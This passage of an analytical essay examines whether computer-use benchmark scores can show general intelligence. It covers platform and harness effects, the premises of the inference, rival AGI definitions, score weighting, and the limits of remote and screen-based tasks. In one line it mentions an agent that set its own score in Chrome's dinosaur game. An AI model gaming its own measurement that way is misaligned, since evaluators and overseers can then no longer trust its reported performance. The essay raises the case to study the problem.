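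Harder tasks are not an obvious explanation, because people scored between 72.6% and 79.8% on all six platforms. Shen and colleagues also adjusted the tasks so that people would need a similar number of steps on each platform. The tasks don't seem too long for the agents either, since people took about three and a half minutes on average, compared with 1.6 hours for the median task in OSWorld 2.0.

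The best agents did better than people on the Android and web tasks, even though many of those tasks use unfamiliar software, which could have hurt the agents. The team built 18 applications of its own, including a bank, a shop and a ride service. These are used in 43 of the Android tasks and all 48 web tasks, but in only two of the 48 Linux tasks.

The rules for acting also differed. The Windows instructions forbid the agent to open a terminal. The Linux instructions don't, so an agent could open one with the mouse and type commands into it, even though it is told to work through the visible desktop. This might account for part of the gap between Linux and Windows, but it can't explain the poor results on macOS, where the instructions don't forbid terminals either.

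On iOS, agents could take only one action per step, while on the other systems they could combine several. Agents on every system saw only their three most recent steps, so an agent on iOS could see at most three past actions, while one on Linux could see more. This probably made iOS harder, but again it doesn't explain the results on macOS.

Unequal training is the explanation that best fits the differences in scores between operating systems. Linux, Android and Chrome run on ordinary servers, so a laboratory can start thousands of copies for its agents to practise on. Windows needs a licence, and macOS and iOS need Apple hardware. The best scores decline in the same order, from 95.8% on Linux to 66.7% on Windows and 41.7% on iOS. Epoch AI also cites an experiment in which agents did worse on an operating system if they had trained on a different one instead of on that one, although some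 of what they had learned carried over.

This explanation is still a guess, because Shen and colleagues did not compare models with different training. It could be tested by giving one model extra training on macOS and another extra training on Linux, then running both on the same macOS tasks. A system's popularity is a poor guide to how well agents perform on it. Shen and colleagues cite figures that give Linux about 3% of desktop web traffic and Windows about 61%. Epoch AI had worried that OSWorld might underrate agents if their developers concentrated on more popular systems, though it didn't expect this to be a big problem. If anything, testing on Linux seems to overrate them.

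### Whose score is it?

The harness can change the result even when the channel stays the same. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested one of OpenAI's models on it in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% in a harness that uses memory features OpenAI designed for its models.

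Those two figures come from different levels of reasoning effort, but that difference doesn't explain the gap. At the maximum level, the scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other. Two levels lower, they were 54.8% and 99.9%. At maximum effort, the higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 in the standard harness.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Models like Astra produce private reasoning before each action. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The other also keeps the private reasoning, and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at that time discarded the reasoning after every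 move and eventually dropped the oldest moves, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced the text it wrote to about a sixth.

The 37-point difference between Astra's scores can't be attributed to the model or the memory alone. Astra needed the memory to reach the 99.9% announced on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, but the memory would have been of little use to a much weaker model. Sol had similar memory settings and scored only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. The second harness also contains no knowledge of the games and no tool for solving them, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far.

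ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it treats all developers alike, and because ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its customers use them this way. Both positions are reasonable. The standard harness is better for comparing models under one rule, while OpenAI's settings are better for predicting how its product will perform.

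José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence, had addressed a more general version of this problem in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). He wanted tests that could apply to people, animals and machines. They can't all take a test through the same senses and movements, so the tester has to adapt the interface to each without changing the ability being tested. For example, a history exam in Braille still tests whether a blind student knows the history, but letting a student use the textbook may change what the exam tests, because the student can look up the answers.

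By that standard, giving people and models the same interface can still be unfair. People playing an ARC-AGI-3 game remember what they were thinking one move ago, but a model can't if the harness deletes its reasoning after each move. Restoring that memory seems more like removing a handicap than giving the model an unfair advantage. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness where it could write and run code, and it built a maze solver for one of the games. The human players had no such tool, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

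The right interface for a computer task depends on which ability the tester wants to measure. Letting an agent write a Python script defeats the purpose of testing whether it can use an unfamiliar screen. But if the test is whether the agent can prepare a correct budget, having to read tiny digits from an image is an irrelevant obstacle. An agent that reads the accessibility tree, which was made for people who can't see the screen, is still using the computer, just as a blind accountant with a screen reader is.

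ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both of its harnesses, clearly labelled. Computer-use benchmarks could do something similar by running each model on the same tasks twice, once with the screen alone and once with every channel available, as Artificial Analysis came close to doing with its office files. A small difference in scores would mean that the agent can manage without the other channels. If the difference were large, a company would know that the agent may struggle with an old program that can be used only through the screen.

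## The argument from computer tasks to general intelligence

Suppose an agent completes 95% of the tasks in a large computer benchmark. Anyone who concludes from this that the agent has general intelligence relies on four premises:

1. *Measurement*: the score records what the agent achieved.
2. *Coverage*: a networked computer can present nearly every task that general intelligence should handle.
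3. *Sampling*: a feasible set of tasks represents that whole domain.
4. *Carry-over*: the agent succeeds on the sample through abilities that also serve in the rest of the domain.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. The measurement premise failed when an agent set its own score in Chrome's dinosaur game. The coverage premise would fail if general intelligence had to include the ability to cook in a stranger's kitchen. The sampling premise would fail if the testers took every task from LibreOffice, and the carry-over premise would fail if the agent had memorised the solutions.

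The argument needs carry-over as a separate premise from sampling. If testers drew tasks at random from the whole domain and kept them secret, the success rate on the sample would be a fair estimate of the success rate across the domain, however the agent achieved it. A pollster can likewise predict an election without knowing why people vote as they do. But nobody has a list of all the tasks to draw from, and developers can practise on the tasks that testers publish. That practice may raise the score without improving performance on other tasks.

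Researchers once made a similar argument about chess, as François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess was known to involve, including reasoning, search, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a program would need these general abilities to play well, as people do. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of them, and neither the program nor the knowledge behind it was useful beyond similar board games.

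Computer tasks vary far more than chess positions, so a single shortcut is unlikely to solve them all. An agent could still have a separate narrow skill for each kind of program.

### What the proposers state and what they assume

OpenAI came close to stating coverage when it launched Universe in 2016. It said that an AI system's training should cover the whole range of problems its developers want it to handle, and that Universe allowed training on the whole range of things a person can do at a computer. The argument also requires those problems to be among the things a person can do at a computer, which OpenAI did not say. It explicitly made carry-over a goal for its future agent and promised to test it separately. It only assumed sampling. OpenAI wrote that if researchers cut the error rate on Universe as they had on ImageNet, they would have made "real progress towards systems with broad,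 general intelligence", but it did not explain why a collection made up mostly of Flash games would represent everything else.

The start-up Adept went further on coverage. According to *act 1 transformer for actions*, a web page about its agent ACT-1, the company would call a system generally intelligent if it could do whatever people do at a computer. Computer tasks then cover general intelligence by definition, but the conclusion is narrower and will not persuade someone who thinks that general intelligence includes looking after a toddler.

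*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) also claims that computers cover almost all tasks, saying that people use them to accomplish "virtually any task". It gives language models an isolated computer on which they can fetch material from the Internet, manage files and run programs, and hypothesizes that this may unlock their potential for general intelligence. One can accept that a computer makes a model more capable and still doubt that computer tasks measure how general the model is.

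*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) treats carry-over as a hypothesis and tests whether abilities learned on software also work in embodied environments, where an agent has to deal with physical space. The researchers entered one agent in four competitions at a computer vision conference, keeping its design, instructions, and keyboard and mouse actions the same. But they also built new software for each competition, through which the agent did its work, so any success would be partly due to the people who turned each problem into a computer task. Success would also support coverage, by showing that such problems can be turned into computer tasks.

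Other researchers take the whole argument for granted. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how efficiently agents work, mentions in its background section that computer-use agents serve as a benchmark for "the general capabilities of AI systems" but gives no reasons.

### Proof, disproof and progress

A proxy is something people measure because they cannot directly measure what they care about. A score on computer tasks can be a proxy for general intelligence in three ways, and each requires different premises.

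| Use of the score | Measurement | Coverage | Sampling | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass proves general intelligence | Few false passes | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| A failure is evidence of its absence | Few false failures | Not needed, if a general intelligence could do the tasks | Not needed | Not needed |
| Rising scores are a sign of progress | Errors that stay about the same over time | Needed only in part | The sampled tasks and the rest must improve together | The gains must carry over |

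Proof is the most demanding use of a test because its conclusion covers the whole domain. A failure can be informative even if the test covers only a small part of that domain. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed five tasks for judging whether a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for general intelligence in a machine, including understanding a film, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) comments that failing some of these tasks may indicate that a system is not an AGI, but that passing them may not be enough to show that it is.

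Probability theory makes the difference clearer. Let $G$ mean that the agent has general intelligence. A test result changes the odds of $G$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid G)}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose a generally intelligent agent would pass a benchmark 95% of the time, and an agent without general intelligence 50% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that an agent is generally intelligent by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.50, or 0.1, so it is much stronger evidence. If developers train agents without general intelligence on the benchmark until they pass 90% of the time, both results become weaker evidence, because a pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.06 and a failure by 0.5.

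For an agent's failures to be evidence that it lacks general intelligence, people must also do better on the same tasks. The students who tried the original OSWorld failed 28% of the tasks, which does not show that they lack general intelligence. A better candidate for such evidence is the iOS result in OS-Omni, where the best agent scored 33.5 points below people, although the harness may account for some of its failures.

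The claim that computer tasks measure progress is more modest, since a score can rise with general ability while both are still low. But Chollet writes that developers can also "buy" performance on a known task, by building in knowledge about it or adding training data, without making the system any better at unfamiliar tasks. If an agent improves on OSWorld because its developer added thousands of hours of practice in LibreOffice, the gain is real but may not help with anything else. A rising score also doesn't measure how far there is left to go, as the much lower completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 showed.

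### What the definitions ask for

The premises refer to the tasks that general intelligence should handle, but researchers disagree about what these are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on levels of ability, human cognitive factors or learning efficiency, and could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone, so other judges might disagree on details. But the relevance of computer benchmarks to general intelligence also varies greatly between definitions.

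#### Reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, with the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$. The agent is a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
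- $\mu$ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and numerical rewards in response to its actions.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on a fixed reference computer.

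There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, and the weight halves with every additional bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Deep Blue has a very low $\Upsilon$ because chess has little weight and the machine does badly at almost everything else.

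An office computer would also have almost no weight. A program that simulates a Linux desktop with all its applications would probably take many millions of bits, which would give the desktop a weight of 2 to the power of minus several million, or practically zero. An agent could pass or fail all of OSWorld with hardly any effect on its $\Upsilon$. If the reference computer already had Linux built in, the desktop would have a short description and therefore a much larger weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change how agents compare, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent agents if the reference computer is simple. No program can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly.

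A computer benchmark shares Legg and Hutter's basic setup, in which an agent acts, observes and earns a score, but the agent learns its goal differently. A computer-use agent gets an instruction in English. Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every agent understands language, so their agent has to work out what to do from the rewards.

#### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

Chollet argues that intelligence should be measured over a stated range of tasks rather than on a single scale for all possible environments, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but very bad at finding the longest route, and they can hardly handle shapes in four dimensions. Chollet considers the range of tasks that matters to humans the only one that researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

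Within that range, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knows before it starts (its priors), the practice it gets (its experience) and the difficulty of generalising. Generalising is difficult when the test differs a lot from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

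An OSWorld score measures only an agent's final skill. If an agent that had practised on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and one that had never seen a spreadsheet got the same score, Chollet would consider the second far more intelligent. Office work also fails nearly all of his other conditions for test tasks. He wants tasks that are unknown to the developers and require no acquired knowledge, not even language, but only what people seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

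The computer itself is not the obstacle, since ARC-AGI-3 uses one to present unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced these games, restates Chollet's definition, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the scoring was meant to compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the ARC puzzles, found that systems of similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, as measured by cost. Cost is only a rough guide to how much practice a system needed.

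Tests with unfamiliar puzzles do not settle the matter either. Models now score near the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of these puzzles, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves one of them has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems. Others question the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

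#### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, classify systems by generality and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and a general one can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Deep Blue was exceptional but narrow. In 2023 Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as an emerging AGI, and they consider a competent AGI the best match for most earlier ideas of AGI.

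Computer benchmarks suit this definition better than the previous two. Morris and colleagues want realistic tasks that people value, and they judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. But OSWorld's human baseline comes from people new to the software, so an agent that beats it qualifies only as "emerging". To qualify as "competent", an agent would have to match the median experienced user, and OSWorld has no score for experienced users.

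#### Human cognitive factors

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and make each worth 10% of the total score. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, the newest model they tested, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

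Most computer tasks require several of these abilities at once, so a failure does not show which one the agent lacked. The tasks seldom involve hearing, and an agent that starts each task from a fresh snapshot, with no memory of the last one, does not need long-term storage. Moving a pointer quickly and accurately, the skill most specific to computers, counts for 1% of the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. A model that cannot form lasting memories may keep everything in a very long working memory, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search for them. A computer makes such workarounds easy because it provides files, notes and a search engine. These help an agent complete tasks such as filing an expense claim, but they also make those tasks an unreliable test of whether the agent itself has a lasting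 memory.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use a different list of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They treat computer control as one way of producing actions, alongside moving a body and using tools. They would test each faculty with its own secret tasks and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In their view, a system that lagged behind people in even one faculty would clearly lack the generality of human intelligence. They still recommend testing whole workflows before deployment, since a profile of separate faculties may not predict how well a system does a particular job.

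#### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Many tasks in computer benchmarks resemble paid work, so the benchmarks seem well suited to this definition. But a benchmark would have to weight its tasks by their share of the economy, and most of OSWorld's tasks came from forums and tutorials. A completion rate also leaves out the cost of running the agent and checking its work, which an employer would count. Some definitions include only work that a person could do remotely, which is much closer to the range of tasks a computer can present.

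Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. A capable system might also earn nothing for legal or social reasons. Profit is an even less direct measure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat $100 billion in profits as the mark of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

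### How weights can reverse a ranking

All these definitions combine results from different kinds of tasks, so they need weights, even if nobody states them. Suppose that two agents attempt three groups of tasks, with these average scores:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Let the groups have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, perhaps because companies pay for a lot of the first kind of work and little of the third. Agent A then leads:

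$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.71$$

Agent B gets 0.60 under any weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, agent A gets $(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 \approx 0.53$, so agent B leads. If the second and third groups split the remaining weight equally, agent A leads when the first group's weight is above about 45%.

In OS-Omni, the leading model depends on how the tasks are weighted. OS-Omni averages its results by platform, which puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, but GPT-6 Astra leads by one task when every task counts equally.

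Hendrycks and colleagues admit that weighting the ten abilities equally is one choice among many. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of an AI that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing long-term memories. The speed score adds nine points to its total, and Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should count as generally intelligent. The total also depends on how the scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would therefore get 90%. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, it would get zero.

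Averaging the scores may not even make sense. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, points out that results from different tasks may not be commensurate, much as one cannot usefully average a running time and a chess rating. He suggests setting a level of acceptable performance for each task and combining only results from tasks of similar difficulty. But someone has to choose the level, and the choice can change which agent does better. If 0.5 is acceptable in the example, agent B passes all three groups and agent A passes two. If the level is 0.7, agent A passes one and agent B passes none.

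An agent that does better than another in every group of tasks ranks higher under any choice of positive weights. A claim of progress is therefore safer when a new agent improves on all kinds of tasks than when it improves on some and gets worse on others.

### Whether there is a single target

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should stop using AGI as its guiding goal because people who use the term seem to agree on an aim when they do not. A vague aim also leads to bad science, because nobody can check whether a test measures it. Machine learning researchers use "generality" in at least eight senses, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its capacity to be trained for any task, and its performance on data not seen in training. The choice of definition also depends on values, such as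 how much economic output should matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more of the people the technology affects in choosing them.

If general intelligence is not a single thing, a computer benchmark cannot prove or disprove that an agent has it. A benchmark can still measure progress toward a specific goal, such as filing expense claims correctly.

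Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that better definitions would solve the problem, though they cannot rule it out. They grant that the Levels of AGI avoid some of the confusion by separating the different disagreements. But they think that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word will attract hype however carefully researchers define it.

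Another reply in Chollet's paper is that he wanted a definition of intelligence that researchers could use to build better tests, and never claimed to have found the one true definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical of this too, because they fear the ARC puzzles have become one more contest for top scores.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist "by reasonable standards". Their argument answers the charge that the term is empty, but people with equally reasonable standards can conclude the opposite. Aguilera Briones expects such disagreements to continue whatever new evidence emerges about AI systems. Contracts and regulations may still depend on whether AGI has arrived, so institutions need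 to set a definition in advance and say who may change it.

The definitions agree on some cases, such as Deep Blue, which lacked general intelligence under all of them. They disagree about systems that are excellent at some things and poor at others, such as the computer-use agents of 2026, which score above people on Linux and far below them on iOS. Anyone who claims or denies that such an agent is generally intelligent should therefore say which tasks count and how much weight each gets.

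## How much of human intellectual work a computer can present

The coverage premise is that a networked computer can present nearly every task that general intelligence should handle. The fact that a computer can run any program does not establish this premise, because the tasks it can present also depend on what is stored on it and what it can connect to.

### What a computer can run, hold and reach

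In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure that can be written as a program, given enough time and memory. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. So if a mind amounts to a program, a computer could run it. But universality doesn't determine which tasks a computer can present to an agent. A program can't work out whether the milk in a particular fridge has gone sour without some information about the milk from a person or a sensor. A computer could simulate the fridge, but then whoever writes the simulation decides whether the milk is sour.

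An actual computer has only some software and data. The standard OSWorld machine has a spreadsheet program and an image editor, but no hospital records or air traffic control system. An agent can download some of what is missing, but not a company's private files.

A network connection lets an agent telephone a supplier, order flour or start a 3D printer in another city, if a person or device is at the other end. Testers often block most of this access, for safety and to give every agent the same test. In OSWorld 2.0, the agent writes to a simulated user and works with web services that the testers run. A computer connected to the world can therefore present many more tasks than the computers researchers usually test agents on.

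### The remote-worker standard

The best argument that a computer can present a wide range of intellectual work compares a networked agent with a person who works remotely. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a system with all the interfaces of a human working virtually, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and Internet access. It would have no body, but it could direct people, order materials, and control existing robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei, who dislikes the term AGI, calls this "powerful AI" and expects it to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and to work on its own for weeks.

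Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher and grantmaker, used a similar standard in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She expects that in the early 2030s AI will outperform every human expert at any task people can do remotely from a computer, such as the remote parts of virology. She treats physical work as a later step. She thinks these systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves, and might automate physical work within a year or two.

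Under this standard, an agent can get physical work done by delegating it. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does. Choosing good experiments is intellectual work that a computer can present, but delegating physical work does not show that the agent can do that work itself.

Earlier ideas of general intelligence were broader. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world when it became clear that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. The definitions narrowed to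 cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection.

If researchers define general intelligence to exclude the tasks that machines do badly, computer tasks will cover all of it only because of that definition. The difficulty of building robots is not a good reason to narrow the definition, though there may be other reasons that are.

### How much work people can do remotely

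The best-known estimate, from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, April 2020), is that 37% of US jobs, which paid 46% of all wages, could be done at home. The paper used O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations partly through surveys. It ruled out an occupation if the survey answers showed, for example, that it involved daily work outdoors or that operating vehicles or equipment was very important.

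Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because they ignored many things that make remote work difficult without ruling it out. When they instead judged each occupation themselves, they got 32%. They also cite a survey in which the median worker thought only 6% of their job could be done from home.

Epoch AI later had GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, label the individual tasks in the same database. It classed 34% of them as remote. Dingel and Neiman's similar figure counts whole jobs, so the two are not directly comparable. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classed as remote.

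Even 13% is far more than chance would produce. If 34% of tasks were remote and they were scattered at random, all five would be remote in only $0.34^5 \approx 0.5\%$ of occupations. Remote tasks are therefore concentrated in certain occupations, but the others have some too. If every task in the 13% were remote, and all occupations had the same number of tasks, the rest would still average

$$\frac{0.34 - 0.13}{0.87} \approx 24\%$$

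remote tasks.

The share of work that a computer can present also changes with technology. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021), occupations that required no physical presence made up 35% of US employment in 2003 and 42% in February 2020. By another measure, based on how much an occupation relied on email, telephone calls and memos, the share rose from less than 10% to almost 50%.

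None of these figures is a share of human abilities. If half of a country's accountants became bus drivers, fewer jobs would be remote, but people's abilities would be the same. A job also counts as non-remote if one essential part of it is physical, however much thinking the rest requires. Dingel and Neiman's method classes only 5% of jobs for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners as remote, though diagnosing an illness is intellectual work. For scientists, the figure is 54% by their main method and 36% by their own judgement.

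The remote third of the economy may therefore require nearly every human intellectual ability, or it may leave out some important ones. To find out, one would have to check, for each ability, whether a computer can present a task that requires it. Employment figures also omit unpaid activities, such as raising a child.

### What a remote worker misses

The first objection is that when a computer presents work that depends on presence and trust, it may leave out some of what makes a good teacher or doctor. Dingel and Neiman's method classes 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which they considered sensible because so many schools were teaching remotely at the time. Excluding teachers would lower their overall estimate by about six percentage points. Epoch AI points out that doctors who switched to video calls may have provided worse care, and that economic statistics may have missed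 the difference.

Carl-Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University argue that AI can't reproduce the value of meeting in person, according to Tech.co's *Remote Jobs Are the Most at Risk From AI, Experts Claim*. Part of this value comes from abilities, such as noticing that a colleague who has just agreed is unhappy about it. A video call can partly test such abilities. Another part comes from being someone others are willing to trust. If a client rejects good advice only because a machine gave it, that isn't evidence that the machine lacks intelligence.

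Tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down, is also hard to reach from a computer. A maintenance worker may know that a certain valve sticks in cold weather, and an agent won't find this in any file. Amodei lists missing data among the limits on even a very intelligent system. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. However, a clever newcomer to the factory wouldn't know about the valve either, so a fair test should let the agent question someone who does.

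Some tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup. Companies are now recording this kind of skill on a large scale. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that the robot maker Figure has committed a billion dollars to paying people to film their chores. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who trains a robot by controlling it as it pours the same cup of coffee, which he can spend eight hours a day doing.

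These recordings of human behaviour seem to help. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A model trained without the recordings completed 9%. So a skill that isn't on any computer today could be on one later.

Judgement formed through bodily experience is a more serious problem for the coverage premise. A physiotherapist can feel that a joint is stiff, and a cook can hear that the oil is too hot. A tester could describe the joint or play a recording of the oil, but then the tester has already picked out what matters. A plumber who photographs a leaking pipe for an AI system has done much of the diagnosis by working out where to point the camera. The computer can present the remaining problem, but it may be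 much easier than the original.

### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, describes a strict version in which a robot must make a cup in three unfamiliar places, each as complex as an ordinary home, without mistakes. He reports that the median expert expects a robot to pass in 2034, but does not name the survey.

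The test is hard because the machine has to do many different things. It must find the kitchen, search the cupboards for a mug and coffee, work out how an unfamiliar coffee maker works, and handle water, a container and a switch. A computer can present some of these tasks. For example, a tester could show an agent photographs of a strange coffee maker and ask which button to press. But the agent would not have to find the mug or set it down without spilling anything.

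Most people find physical tasks such as making coffee easier than preparing a tax return. For machines the reverse is often true, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), a model trained to control robots turned on an electric kettle in 90% of attempts in simulated kitchens but prepared coffee in only 22%. *RoboCasa365* (2026) tested another model in the same simulation and found that it often failed to place the mug correctly under the coffee machine.

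Real robots are improving quickly. A robot built at the University of Edinburgh makes instant coffee, finding a mug by working out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has not encountered before and adapting if somebody bumps the mug. In February 2026, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) still placed cooking simple meals at an "early research stage", because robots had shown only fragments of the task. Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, reports that in December a humanoid robot made its company's founder a burger from start to finish in a single take. One successful video doesn't show how often the robot fails or how it would manage in somebody else's kitchen.

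Forecasts in this field can also be too cautious. The roboticist Benjie Holson set household challenges for humanoid robots when he thought home robots were 15 years away. Robots beat the challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But Rivière and Denain put the average reliability of one company's robots on these tasks at around 52%, which would be far too low for the strict coffee test.

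### Whether general intelligence needs a body

One objection to the coffee test is that it measures something other than intelligence. A person who becomes paralysed can no longer make coffee, but nobody concludes that they have become less intelligent. Morris and colleagues also exclude physical tasks from their levels of AGI.

Paralysed people can use their intelligence without moving, but most of them spent years moving around and handling things before they were paralysed. Their example therefore doesn't show that people could acquire intelligence without moving. One of the Edinburgh researchers argues that human intelligence comes from combining reasoning, movement and perception, which is close to the view behind Brooks's case for building robots.

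Language models are evidence against the stronger claim that all intellectual work depends on having a body, because they can prepare spreadsheets and slides almost perfectly without one. However, they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have picked up the results of bodily experience second-hand. This seems to be enough for much office work, but perhaps not for assessing a stiff joint, where the evidence comes through touch.

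It is therefore plausible that computer tasks can cover general intelligence, if the term means the ability to do intellectual work whose evidence can be shown on a screen. As with Adept's definition, any conclusion about general intelligence must then be limited to that kind of work.

### Putting physical spaces on a screen

Another reply is that an agent can reach the physical world by operating devices through software, as people already do. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) mentions a home robot called Neo that attempts chores while a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely.

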